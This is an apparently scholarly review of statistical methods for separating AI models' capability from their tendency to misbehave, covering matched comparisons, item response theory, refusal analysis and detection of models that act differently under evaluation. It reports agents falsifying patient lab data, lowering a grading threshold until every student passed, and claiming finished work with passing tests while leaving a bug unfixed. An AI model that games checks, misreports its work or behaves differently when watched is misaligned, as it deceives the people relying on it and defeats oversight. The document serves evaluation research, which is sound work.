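Within each family, larger models misbehave exactly as often as smaller ones. But a line through all six models rises by 0.26 percentage points per point of capability, and the correlation is 0.88. The pooled slope is a weighted average:

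pooled slope = w × slope between families + (1 − w) × slope within families,

where w is the share of the variance in capability that lies between families. Here w is 77 percent. The slope between families is the 10-point gap in misbehavior divided by the 30-point gap in average capability, or 0.33, and the slope within families is zero. The pooled slope is therefore 0.77 × 0.33 = 0.26.

The two slopes give very different forecasts. For a new Alder model with a capability score of 80, the pooled line predicts misbehavior in about 16 percent of runs, while the line fitted only to Alder models predicts 5 percent.

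The ladder's forecast may be wrong, because the data also fit another explanation. Perhaps any model that scores above 55, whoever made it, can spot an opportunity to cheat that weaker models miss, and the rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent as a result. No Alder model scores above 50 and no Birch model scores below 60, so the data from these six models can't show whether the jump comes from a difference between developers or a threshold in capability. Testing an Alder model that scores 70 would help settle the question.

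### Better advice that is no safer

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a real panel of 15 models. Its 400 messages are written as if by people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solution to their problem, such as a student who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. The messages leave out the obstacle, so the model has to infer it. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded each model's advice from 1 to 5 on several dimensions.

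One dimension is whether the person could follow the advice. The paper calls this "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's theory of what people are able to do, but "feasibility" is a clearer name here because the dimension does not measure general capability. Another dimension is harm, where a higher score means the advice is safer to follow.

| Comparison | Change in feasibility | Change in harm score (positive = safer) |
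|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| gpt-oss 20B to gpt-oss 120B | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

Within the Claude and Gemini families, more capable models gave much more feasible advice, but it was hardly any safer. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. Across all 15 models, though, the feasibility and harm scores have a correlation of 0.92, and the harm score (higher is safer) rises by 0.47 for each extra point of feasibility. That slope predicts a rise of 0.33 from Sonnet to Opus, but the harm score fell slightly. Much of the pooled trend comes from four weak open-weight models with feasibility scores below 2. Without them, the correlation is 0.65 and the slope falls by half.

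Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, because the model version changes too. Only the two gpt-oss models were released together as a smaller and a larger version. The largest gain in safety came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are different generations, and it was mostly in avoiding physical harm (+0.75) rather than punishment by family, employers or community (+0.23). The safety and feasibility scores also overlap, since advice that assumes the police are trustworthy can be both infeasible and dangerous.

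The same scores allow some matching across developers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a feasibility score of 3.63, and their harm scores are almost identical (2.86 and 2.91). GPT-6.1 Sol has no match because its feasibility score is 0.54 above the next highest.

### Two ladders that moved in opposite directions

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested agents on tasks where the honest result misses a target. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 qualify and another 25 narrowly miss the cutoff. MiniMax M2.7 called those 25 patients' lab results data entry errors and overwrote them.

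The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions. One version requires the model to reach a target, and the other only gives it an incentive to. Four AI models grade each run from 0 to 5, and a median grade of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation. The benchmark first appeared in December 2025. In a later version that tested newer models, Li and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families.

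| Family | Smaller model's rate | Larger model's rate | Only the larger violated | Only the smaller violated | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 runs | 4 runs | 66 runs |
| Qwen3.6 (27B and Max-Preview) | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 run | 13 runs | 66 runs |

The larger model misbehaved more than the smaller one in the gpt-oss family and less in the Qwen family. The 95 percent intervals for the rates overlap widely in both families (for gpt-oss, 17.5 to 41.2 percent and 23.8 to 50.0 percent). But separate intervals are a poor guide when both models face the same scenarios, as Li and colleagues point out about other pairs of models. A better comparison uses only the runs where one model misbehaved and the other didn't. If size made no difference, the larger and smaller models would be equally likely to be the one that misbehaved in each of those runs.

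On that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur 18 percent of the time, so the increase for gpt-oss could easily be chance. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur 0.2 percent of the time, but that figure is too low because the two versions of a scenario are not independent. If both versions always changed together, the 13 runs could represent as few as seven scenarios, and a split of 7 to 1 or more uneven would occur 7 percent of the time. The improvement in Qwen is therefore probably real, and it provides most of the evidence that the two families changed in opposite directions.

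The transcripts suggest why size could have either effect. In one scenario, at least 85 percent of students had to pass an assessment. The 20B model ran the grading script, got a pass rate of 71 percent and stopped. The 120B model read the script's code, found that it could set the passing grade, and tried lower grades until every student passed. The smaller model may have behaved well here partly because it lacked skill or curiosity.

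In another scenario, an agent chose tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, and its plan would get a green rating only if it cost no more than $500. The smaller Qwen model left out the abdominal scan to stay within the budget. Max-Preview recognized that the patient might need urgent surgery, included the scan and accepted a red rating.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to grade its own runs. The 20B gpt-oss model judged 61 percent of its violations to be unethical, and the 120B model judged 90 percent. The smaller Qwen model judged 71 percent of its violations to be unethical, and the larger one 96 percent. The larger model in both families was better at recognizing its own misconduct, but only the larger Qwen model committed less of it than its smaller counterpart.

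The study assumes that models in the same family were trained with the same method. This is more doubtful for Qwen, whose larger model is proprietary and whose smaller one is open-weight. The two may also differ less in capability than their sizes suggest, since Li and colleagues note that the 27B model is reportedly unusually capable for its size.

### Larger models and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail in very different ways. One may make the same mistake every time, while the other makes it only occasionally. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by asking models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

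error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40 to 60 percent even though the larger model has half the error and less variance.

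In this study, Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted exam questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions, incoherence stayed constant or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy.

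The team also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Here they did control the training recipe. The larger networks were more incoherent because bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks improved faster at identifying the right objective than at pursuing it consistently.

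Hägele and colleagues summarize the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Reasoning length matters more. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of all sizes were almost equally incoherent, and incoherence rose with reasoning length on every type of task the team tested, including questions about AI safety.

These ladder results concern wrong answers on exams, so they do not show whether larger models misbehave more. But if capable models fail inconsistently on hard tasks, one run per scenario measures their conduct noisily, and a matched comparison needs repeated runs. Li and colleagues ran each version of a scenario once per model, at the setting that makes the model's output most predictable.

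### Developers at equal capability

To test agents for deception, Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task. The neutral version is a routine request, and the induced version adds a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, a conflict between goals or a gap in checking. They compared deception on each of the three types of task with scores on a related capability test, using SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, for coding.

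| Model | Coding, neutral | Coding, induced | Tool use, induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 68.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4% | 64.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.2% | 28.0% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6% | 31.7% | 36.8% |

At similar levels of coding capability, the two newer Claude models deceived about twice as often as the GPT models under inducement. In one transcript, Claude Opus 5 was told that only work reported as completed would count. It found a bug, did not fix it, and reported that the task was complete and all tests were passing.

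With 432 coding tasks, sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 30 points. But the gap appears only in coding, and only for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In tasks that involve using tools and reporting the results, those two models deceived no more than the GPT models. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Claude model, deceived about as often as the GPT models in coding, but much more often than every other model in the table in tool use. The matching is also loose, because the team compared the models on a chart instead of setting a caliper.

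GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are a second matched pair. They have similar scores on the capability test for long office tasks, but under inducement GLM deceived in 94 percent of those tasks and Sol in 48 percent.

Wang and colleagues' larger panel allows comparisons within and between developers. Six developers had at least four models each. In this table, a positive correlation means that a developer's more capable models behaved more safely.

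| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages are near zero because strong positive and negative correlations cancel out, so −0.14 does not describe any of the six developers. The individual correlations are also weak evidence, since none is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Even Mistral's −1.00 is not, because four models would produce a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in 12 by chance. Nearly all of Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum for avoiding blackmail and leaks, so its +0.71 may reflect very small differences between models.

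Developers differed more clearly from one another, with effect sizes of 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks after Wang and colleagues removed capability from the safety rankings. These effect sizes are corrected for chance. Without that correction, differences between the seven developers with at least three models accounted for 51 and 67 percent of the variation, but sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19 percent.

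### What a developer difference can be attributed to

A gap between two matched models shows that they behaved differently under the test conditions, which may be all a customer needs to know. But a comparison of finished models can't show which of the developers' choices caused the gap, because two developers can differ in their training data, how much reinforcement learning they use, what they teach their models to refuse and when they release them.

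A developer's models may not have a common level of misbehavior. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the rate for OpenAI's models ranged from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 36.2 percent for gpt-oss 120B. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 and by 23 points from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20. Of the nine changes from an older model to a newer one, only these two were clearly larger than chance would explain. They are similar in size to many of the gaps between companies.

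Which developer looks better can also depend on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, while GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 21.2 percent. On Xu and colleagues' coding tasks, however, Claude Opus 5 deceived about twice as often as the GPT-5.6 models. These results don't conflict, because the models are from different generations and the tests measure different kinds of misconduct, but they show that no single ranking of the two companies holds across all tests.

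The wording of a test can affect results as much as which developer made the model. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of reasons to deceive from one to four in the same type of tool-use task, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, and its refusal rate rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. They suggest that the added pressure made the dishonest purpose more obvious. The 39-point drop is about as large as the gap between Claude and GPT in coding. A developer whose safety training targets obvious manipulation could therefore look much better or worse depending on how subtle the test is.

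The grader can also contribute to a developer gap. In Li and colleagues' study, three of the four grader models were 2.5 to 5 percentage points more lenient toward their own runs than the other graders were. Xu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 as their main judge, but favoritism toward Claude can't explain why the Claude models did worse in coding, because it would have made that gap look smaller. The judge also agreed with human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

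Technical problems can also be specific to a developer. In Wang and colleagues' expanded panel, GPT-5 gave a usable answer on only 20.1 percent of the records in R-Judge, and the team excluded several other models because their answers were cut off or their reasoning never ended. The team attributes these exclusions to incompatibilities between its test software and the services that supplied the models. When such failures are common among one developer's models, those left in the panel may not be typical of that developer.

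## Latent-variable models that separate ability from disposition

Regression and matching both compare models that have the same capability score on other tests. A latent-variable model uses many individual responses to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as an ability or a disposition, and it can estimate several at once. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities and propensities are stable features of a system, and that evaluators often confuse them with observed performance.

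### One trait

The two-parameter logistic model is a widely used item response model. It applies the curve behind the Epoch index to single questions or scenarios instead of whole benchmarks, and gives the chance that a test-taker responds to an item in a particular way:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which corresponds to the benchmark slope in Epoch's formula.

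Two agents with the same misbehavior rate can get different trait estimates. Suppose three scenarios tempt agents to falsify a report. All three have a difficulty of 0, and their discriminations are 0.5, 1 and 2. One agent misbehaves only in the scenario with a discrimination of 2, and another only in the one with a discrimination of 0.5. If traits follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimates are about 0.1 for the first agent and −0.6 for the second.

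Items also differ in how much information they give about a given test-taker. That information is a² × P × (1 − P), so if two items have the same a, one with P = 0.99 for a model gives about one twenty-fifth as much information about it as one with P = 0.5.

The meaning of θ depends on the items, not the formula. If the items are exam questions, θ is an ability. If they are opportunities to cheat, θ is whatever makes some models cheat successfully more often than others, which could be skill, inclination or both.

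### Two traits

A multidimensional model gives each test-taker several traits. For misbehavior, the simplest version has an ability and a disposition:

log-odds of misbehavior = w₁ × ability + w₂ × disposition − d.

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each trait matters for the item, and d determines how rare the misbehavior is overall. If both weights are 1 and d is 3 for every scenario in a test, two invented models, Able and Willing, misbehave equally often. A second set of items measures ability alone, for example by telling the models to perform the same acts in an authorized exercise. The log-odds of success on those items are ability − 1.

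| Model | Ability | Disposition | Misbehavior rate | Success on ability-only items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Willing | 0 | 2 | 27% | 27% |

Adding more misbehavior scenarios of the same kind would not separate the two models, because every scenario depends only on the sum of a model's ability and disposition. This is an identification problem, meaning that different trait values predict the same data. The ability-only items solve it here by showing that Able has an ability of 2. Since its traits add up to 2, its disposition must be 0.

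Any error in the ability estimate shifts the disposition estimate by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the ability-only items overstate Able's ability by 0.5, its estimated disposition will be 0.5 too low. Across a panel of models, such errors make capable models look better behaved than they are and can create a spurious negative correlation between ability and disposition.

The solution also relied on knowing that both weights were 1. If researchers have to estimate the weights, the same data also fit an explanation in which ability doesn't affect misbehavior and Able is as inclined to misbehave as Willing.

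| Account | Weight of ability in misbehavior scenarios | Able's disposition | Willing's disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill helps | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Skill is irrelevant | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The second account replaces disposition with the sum of disposition and ability, and removes the separate ability term from the formula. Both accounts predict the same rates on every item, including the ability-only items. In the first account, capability helps a model carry out misbehavior, while in the second, capability is associated with a worse disposition.

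Items that depend on disposition alone would show which account is correct. If the log-odds of misbehaving on such an item are disposition − 1, Able would misbehave 27 percent of the time under the first account and 73 percent under the second. Sehwag and colleagues' forbidden tool is close to such an item because it takes no inputs, though a model still has to understand the situation.

Researchers without such items can assume that ability and disposition are uncorrelated across models. This assumption makes the problem solvable, but it defines disposition as whatever ability can't predict, which makes disposition a kind of regression residual with the same risk of over-adjustment.

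### Adding traits or multiplying them

Adding the traits implies that a strong enough disposition can make up for a complete lack of skill, which is implausible for an act like sabotage. Psychologists call such a model compensatory. A non-compensatory model instead multiplies the chance that the AI is able to carry out the act by the chance that it is inclined to. The table compares the additive formula above with a product of two logistic curves, each with a difficulty of 1.

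| Ability | Disposition | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | −2 | 27% | 5% |

The additive model treats the three as interchangeable. In the multiplicative model, a highly skilled model with little inclination to misbehave rarely does so.

### Why a factor does not name itself

Researchers who fit several traits without deciding in advance which items depend on which trait can rotate the traits freely. A rotation replaces each trait with a mixture of the originals and changes the weights to match. For example, a rotation can turn the ability and disposition of Able and Willing into a "sum" trait, (ability + disposition) ÷ √2, and a "difference" trait, (ability − disposition) ÷ √2.

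| Item | Weights on ability and disposition | Weights on sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-only | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Misbehavior scenario | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |
| Disposition-only | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |

Both sets of weights predict the same rate for every model on every item, so data cannot distinguish between them. Software usually picks a rotation in which each item has a large weight on one factor and small weights on the rest. This makes the factors easier to describe, but it is not evidence that they are the real causes.

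Researchers then name each factor after the items with the largest weights. In the rotated version above, the misbehavior scenarios depend only on the sum, so a researcher might name that factor "misalignment". Able would score as high on it as Willing, entirely because of Able's skill.

The main factor in capability benchmarks often just reflects model size. Kearns included size in the statistical model as an observed variable that influences latent capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor and fit better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalize complexity. A study of misbehavior could include training computation or release date as observed variables in the same way.

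Alternatively, researchers can fix some weights at zero before fitting, which is called confirmatory analysis. For two traits that may be correlated, researchers need at least one item that depends only on ability and one that depends only on disposition. They have to justify those zeros from the design of the items, because the fit alone can't prove them.

### Better judgment or more refusals

Refusal tests often include two kinds of items, harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, turns a model's refusal rates on the two kinds into two separate numbers. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

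discriminability = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2.

Suppose one model refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 98 percent and 50 percent. Both have a discriminability of about 2, so they separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well. The second looks safer on harmful requests alone because its criterion is −1 instead of 0, meaning that it refuses more readily.

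*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to study system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or company gives a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt, each at three levels of detail. From the vaguest prompts to the most specific, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more. Average discriminability hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering.

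Discriminability resembles an ability and the criterion resembles a disposition, but only imperfectly. A model that recognizes every harmful request and helps anyway has a discriminability near zero, just like a model that can't tell the requests apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore say that their analysis does not directly measure whether models recognize harm. The labels are also uncertain, since a human rater agreed with the automated judge on only 69 percent of 105 responses. The three frontier models each answered at most 30 of the requests used for this analysis, compared with 850 for the other ten.

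### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. They treated the safe response to each item as the correct answer and fitted a separate two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark. This gave each AI model up to eight trait estimates, which they call abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete results.

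One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69 percent, and three 77 percent. Petrova and Burden, by contrast, found a single dominant alignment factor. The table lists the benchmarks that define each of the three factors and how the researchers scored them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
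| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score and classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

Refusal strictness is the best-supported factor. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), and both benchmarks correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Differences in how readily models refuse would produce this pattern, much as a shift in criterion would in signal detection.

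The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, yet it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench contains plainly harmful requests, yet it falls under contextual harm with Health-ORSC, a test of health-related requests. The factors also match the scoring methods exactly, so the groupings may partly reflect how the researchers scored the responses, as in Desai and colleagues' study. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would test this.

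Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, "not necessarily validated constructs". Some of their criteria for the number of factors favored three and others two, and they treat only the presence of at least two as a robust finding.

The fit included no general capability benchmark, so the study can't separate ability from safety. Each factor may partly reflect capability. Truthfulness is the most likely to, because scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA closely tracked general capability in 2024. The 77 percent therefore describes how much safety scores vary together, but not whether skill or disposition causes the variation.

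Adding exam questions would help but would not be enough. If models that did better on exams also scored higher on truthfulness, the reason could be that truthful answers require knowledge or that developers of capable models train them to be more honest. Telling these explanations apart would take items that require no outside knowledge, such as questions whose answers appear in the prompt.

### Models that change their behavior during tests

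Item response models can also detect response patterns that are improbable at any trait value, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. A test-taker with such a pattern may have the same overall score as an ordinary one. Examiners use this "person-fit" check to find cheating.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the check to models whose system prompt told them to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of normal models, it caught 90 percent of runs in which the models were cautious only on their weakest category of harm, but just 35 percent of runs in which they were cautious throughout.

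A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like a model with a different disposition, and its responses fit the statistical model well. Comparing the model's results with its own earlier ones caught 84 percent of the runs in which this happened. But an evaluator who has only seen a model's behavior in tests has no such baseline, and models that train themselves to hide may be harder to catch than models prompted to hide.

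### Dispositions with an ideal band

AI models can be too cautious as well as too reckless, which is why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a curve that rises and then falls. They give each item a band of suitable dispositions, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. A model is likely to succeed on the item only if its disposition θ lies within the band:

P = K × s(a′ × (θ − L)) × s(a′ × (U − θ)), where s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

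The constants K and a′ make the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its edges, however wide the band is. If r is half the width of the band and a is the basic steepness, then

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and K = 1 ÷ s(a′ × r)².

For a band from −1 to 3 with a = 1, r is 2, a′ is 1.65 and K is 1.08. A model with a disposition of 1 always succeeds. The chance of success is 54 percent for a model with a disposition of −1 or 3, and 4 percent for one at −3 or 5.

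In one of the paper's examples, a model that prefers red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the $200 item has a wider band.

As U goes to infinity, K approaches 1, a′ approaches a, and the formula becomes s(a × (θ − L)), the two-parameter logistic model with a difficulty of L. In this framework, an ability is a trait that a model can never have too much of.

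To keep ability from affecting the estimates, the team wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four dispositions: color preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). Each question has one option for each extreme of the disposition and a third that is clearly bad whatever the model's disposition. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question using a written rubric. Easy questions measure only disposition, as long as every model in the panel finds them easy.

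The researchers then used system prompts to push twelve models toward one extreme or the other, in seven steps. For most model-disposition pairs, the correlation between the instructed and estimated levels was at least 0.9. Some models hardly responded, such as Nemo, whose correlation for introversion was 0.12. When a model's answers never change across the available bands, the formula can't estimate its disposition. In one setting, the estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.7, with a margin of error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to 3.

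To test other tasks, the team trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. The inputs were ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities, with or without ratings of the band of each disposition that suited the question. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the ultracrepidarianism rating raised the average AUROC for unsteered models from 0.673 to 0.689.

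The team repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, adding dispositions did not significantly change the AUROC (+0.0015). When the team held out a whole benchmark, adding dispositions raised the AUROC by 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models. These gains are small, and they come from ratings of the questions, not from the team's estimate of each model's disposition, so they are better evidence for the rubrics than for the estimates.

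### A battery of 28 propensities

Romero and colleagues extended the method in October 2026 to 28 propensities, including need for power, Machiavellianism, conformity and altruism. They released a rubric for each propensity and 8,376 synthetic questions set in high-risk contexts such as cybersecurity and financial advice. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a particular band, and GPT-5.1 then estimated its band without being shown the intended one.

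Two language models agreed exactly on both ends of the band for 30.5 percent of the questions, and to within one level on both ends for 83.2 percent. Among the propensities with 420 questions each, exact agreement ranged from 6 percent for psychopathy to 62 percent for cooperativeness. The differences mostly canceled out on average, which limits the harm to a trait estimate based on many questions. Agreement between two language models that share a rubric is still weak evidence that the bands are right, as the team acknowledges. The team has not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities.

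The intended bands all extend to one end of the scale, for example from −1 to +3 or from −3 to 0. No question was designed to penalize both too little and too much of a propensity, so the battery doesn't yet test the feature that distinguishes the ideal-band model from the ordinary one.

### An audit of HarmBench

A trait estimate is hard to interpret if a benchmark measures several traits but reports one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether HarmBench has this problem, using results that HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, published for 81 models on 398 items. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67 percent. On three other refusal tests on the leaderboard, it was between 92 and 94 percent, which left too little variation to analyze.

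The team fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to 80 percent of the responses and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on held-out responses |
|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
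| Two traits, weights left free | 0.287 |
| Three traits, fixed by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, fixed by type of harm | 0.255 |

One trait was clearly too few. The team prefers the three-trait version, which separates direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. It predicts nearly as well as the seven-trait version with fewer parameters.

The copyright items show how ability can enter a refusal score. A model that never memorized a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes without having refused anything. Consistent with this, the copyright trait correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two traits, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. But memorization doesn't explain everything, because a two-trait fit still predicted the remaining items slightly better than a one-trait fit (0.278 against 0.293).

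The audit also tested for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same trait value have different chances of passing an item. In a fair arithmetic test, boys and girls of equal ability should do equally well on every question. Stewart and his co-authors grouped models into three bands by their overall refusal score and compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 within each band. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 datasets with no difference between the developers.

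Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 items when they matched the models on one overall score, but only one when they matched them separately on each of the three traits. Many apparent differences between the developers on single items may therefore come from mixing several traits in one score. Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that the developers are alike. Matching on separate traits can hide real differences between developers, because the researchers estimate those traits from the same items they are testing. The study could also have missed a real difference because it had only eleven models, spread over three bands.

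This test is different from comparing average safety. Closed models passed 78 percent of items on average and open-weight models 51 percent, but the test flagged no items after matching models on overall score. The gap was spread across the whole benchmark, so closed and open-weight models with the same overall score behaved alike on each item.

Researchers could apply the same test to the ability items they use to adjust for capability. If one developer's models had memorized a few exam questions, those questions would stand out. But if the models had memorized most of the exam, the test would detect little, because the matching score would be inflated.

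### A capability index with four axes

In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index from one ability to four and added several levels of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single ability score couldn't describe both people and AI models, because most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

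Each benchmark has four positive weights, one for each ability, and its curve starts at the score that random guessing would give. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

- Fluid intelligence, from puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from GPQA, FrontierMath and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP.
- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software engineering.
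- Legacy question answering, from older tests that models had nearly mastered by 2024.

WMDP's place on the science axis fits the earlier evidence that it measures knowledge. All four axes measure abilities, so the index can't estimate a disposition by itself. But in tests of agents, the agentic axis could serve as the kind of specific control Lewis recommends.

Only 6 percent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, which was too few to determine the axes, and repeated fits produced different ones. The fits agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the one before it. Even then, four of ten fits placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version.

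Under the second assumption, a new model with few benchmark results gets part of its estimated ability from its place in the series, so a researcher who controls for that estimate is partly controlling for release order. The problem is worst on the legacy axis because no frontier model had been run on the tests that define it most purely.

The team also tried multiplying the abilities instead of adding them, but that fit did not converge on a stable answer. They used the additive version partly because the data were limited.

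### Thousands of items and a few hundred models

Psychologists usually give a short test to thousands of people, whereas AI researchers usually have many test items and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,055 items and 134 models when they checked their results by fitting up to four traits directly to the items. With four traits, each item needs four weights and a difficulty, so the fit had about 25,000 parameters, and each item's five parameters had to be estimated from 134 yes-or-no responses.

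Some of these estimates have no finite value. If every model above a certain trait value passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination grows. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme values toward plausible ones. The team tested its priors by splitting the models into two halves. Without priors, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept 28 percent of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68 and 76 percent.

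Larger panels of models exist for capability benchmarks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 1,000 open-weight models and 14,042 questions, about 14 million responses. It argues that with so many models, the data outweigh the priors. But open-weight models are often derived from one another, so the 1,000 models are not independent observations.

Estimating every model's trait and every item's parameters together, as free quantities, can bias the results because each added model brings another unknown. This is called the incidental parameters problem. Suppose two items differ only in difficulty, by an amount g. Models that pass both or neither provide no information about g. Among models that pass exactly one, the share that pass the easier item is s(g), where s is the logistic function. Joint estimation places each of these models halfway between the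 two difficulties, where a gap of g would give it only an s(g ÷ 2) chance of passing the easier item. To match the data, the estimated gap has to be twice the real one.

This bias shrinks as each model answers more items, so it is probably small with thousands of questions and matters more for tests with a handful of scenarios. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid the bias by averaging over a bell curve of possible trait values while estimating the item parameters.

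Studies of agent misbehavior have much smaller panels. With 20 models, 40 scenarios and two traits, a researcher would have to estimate three parameters for each scenario and two for each model, or 160 in total. Running each model once on each scenario gives 800 responses. Repeating the runs would not help much, because each scenario's parameters would still be estimated from only 20 models.

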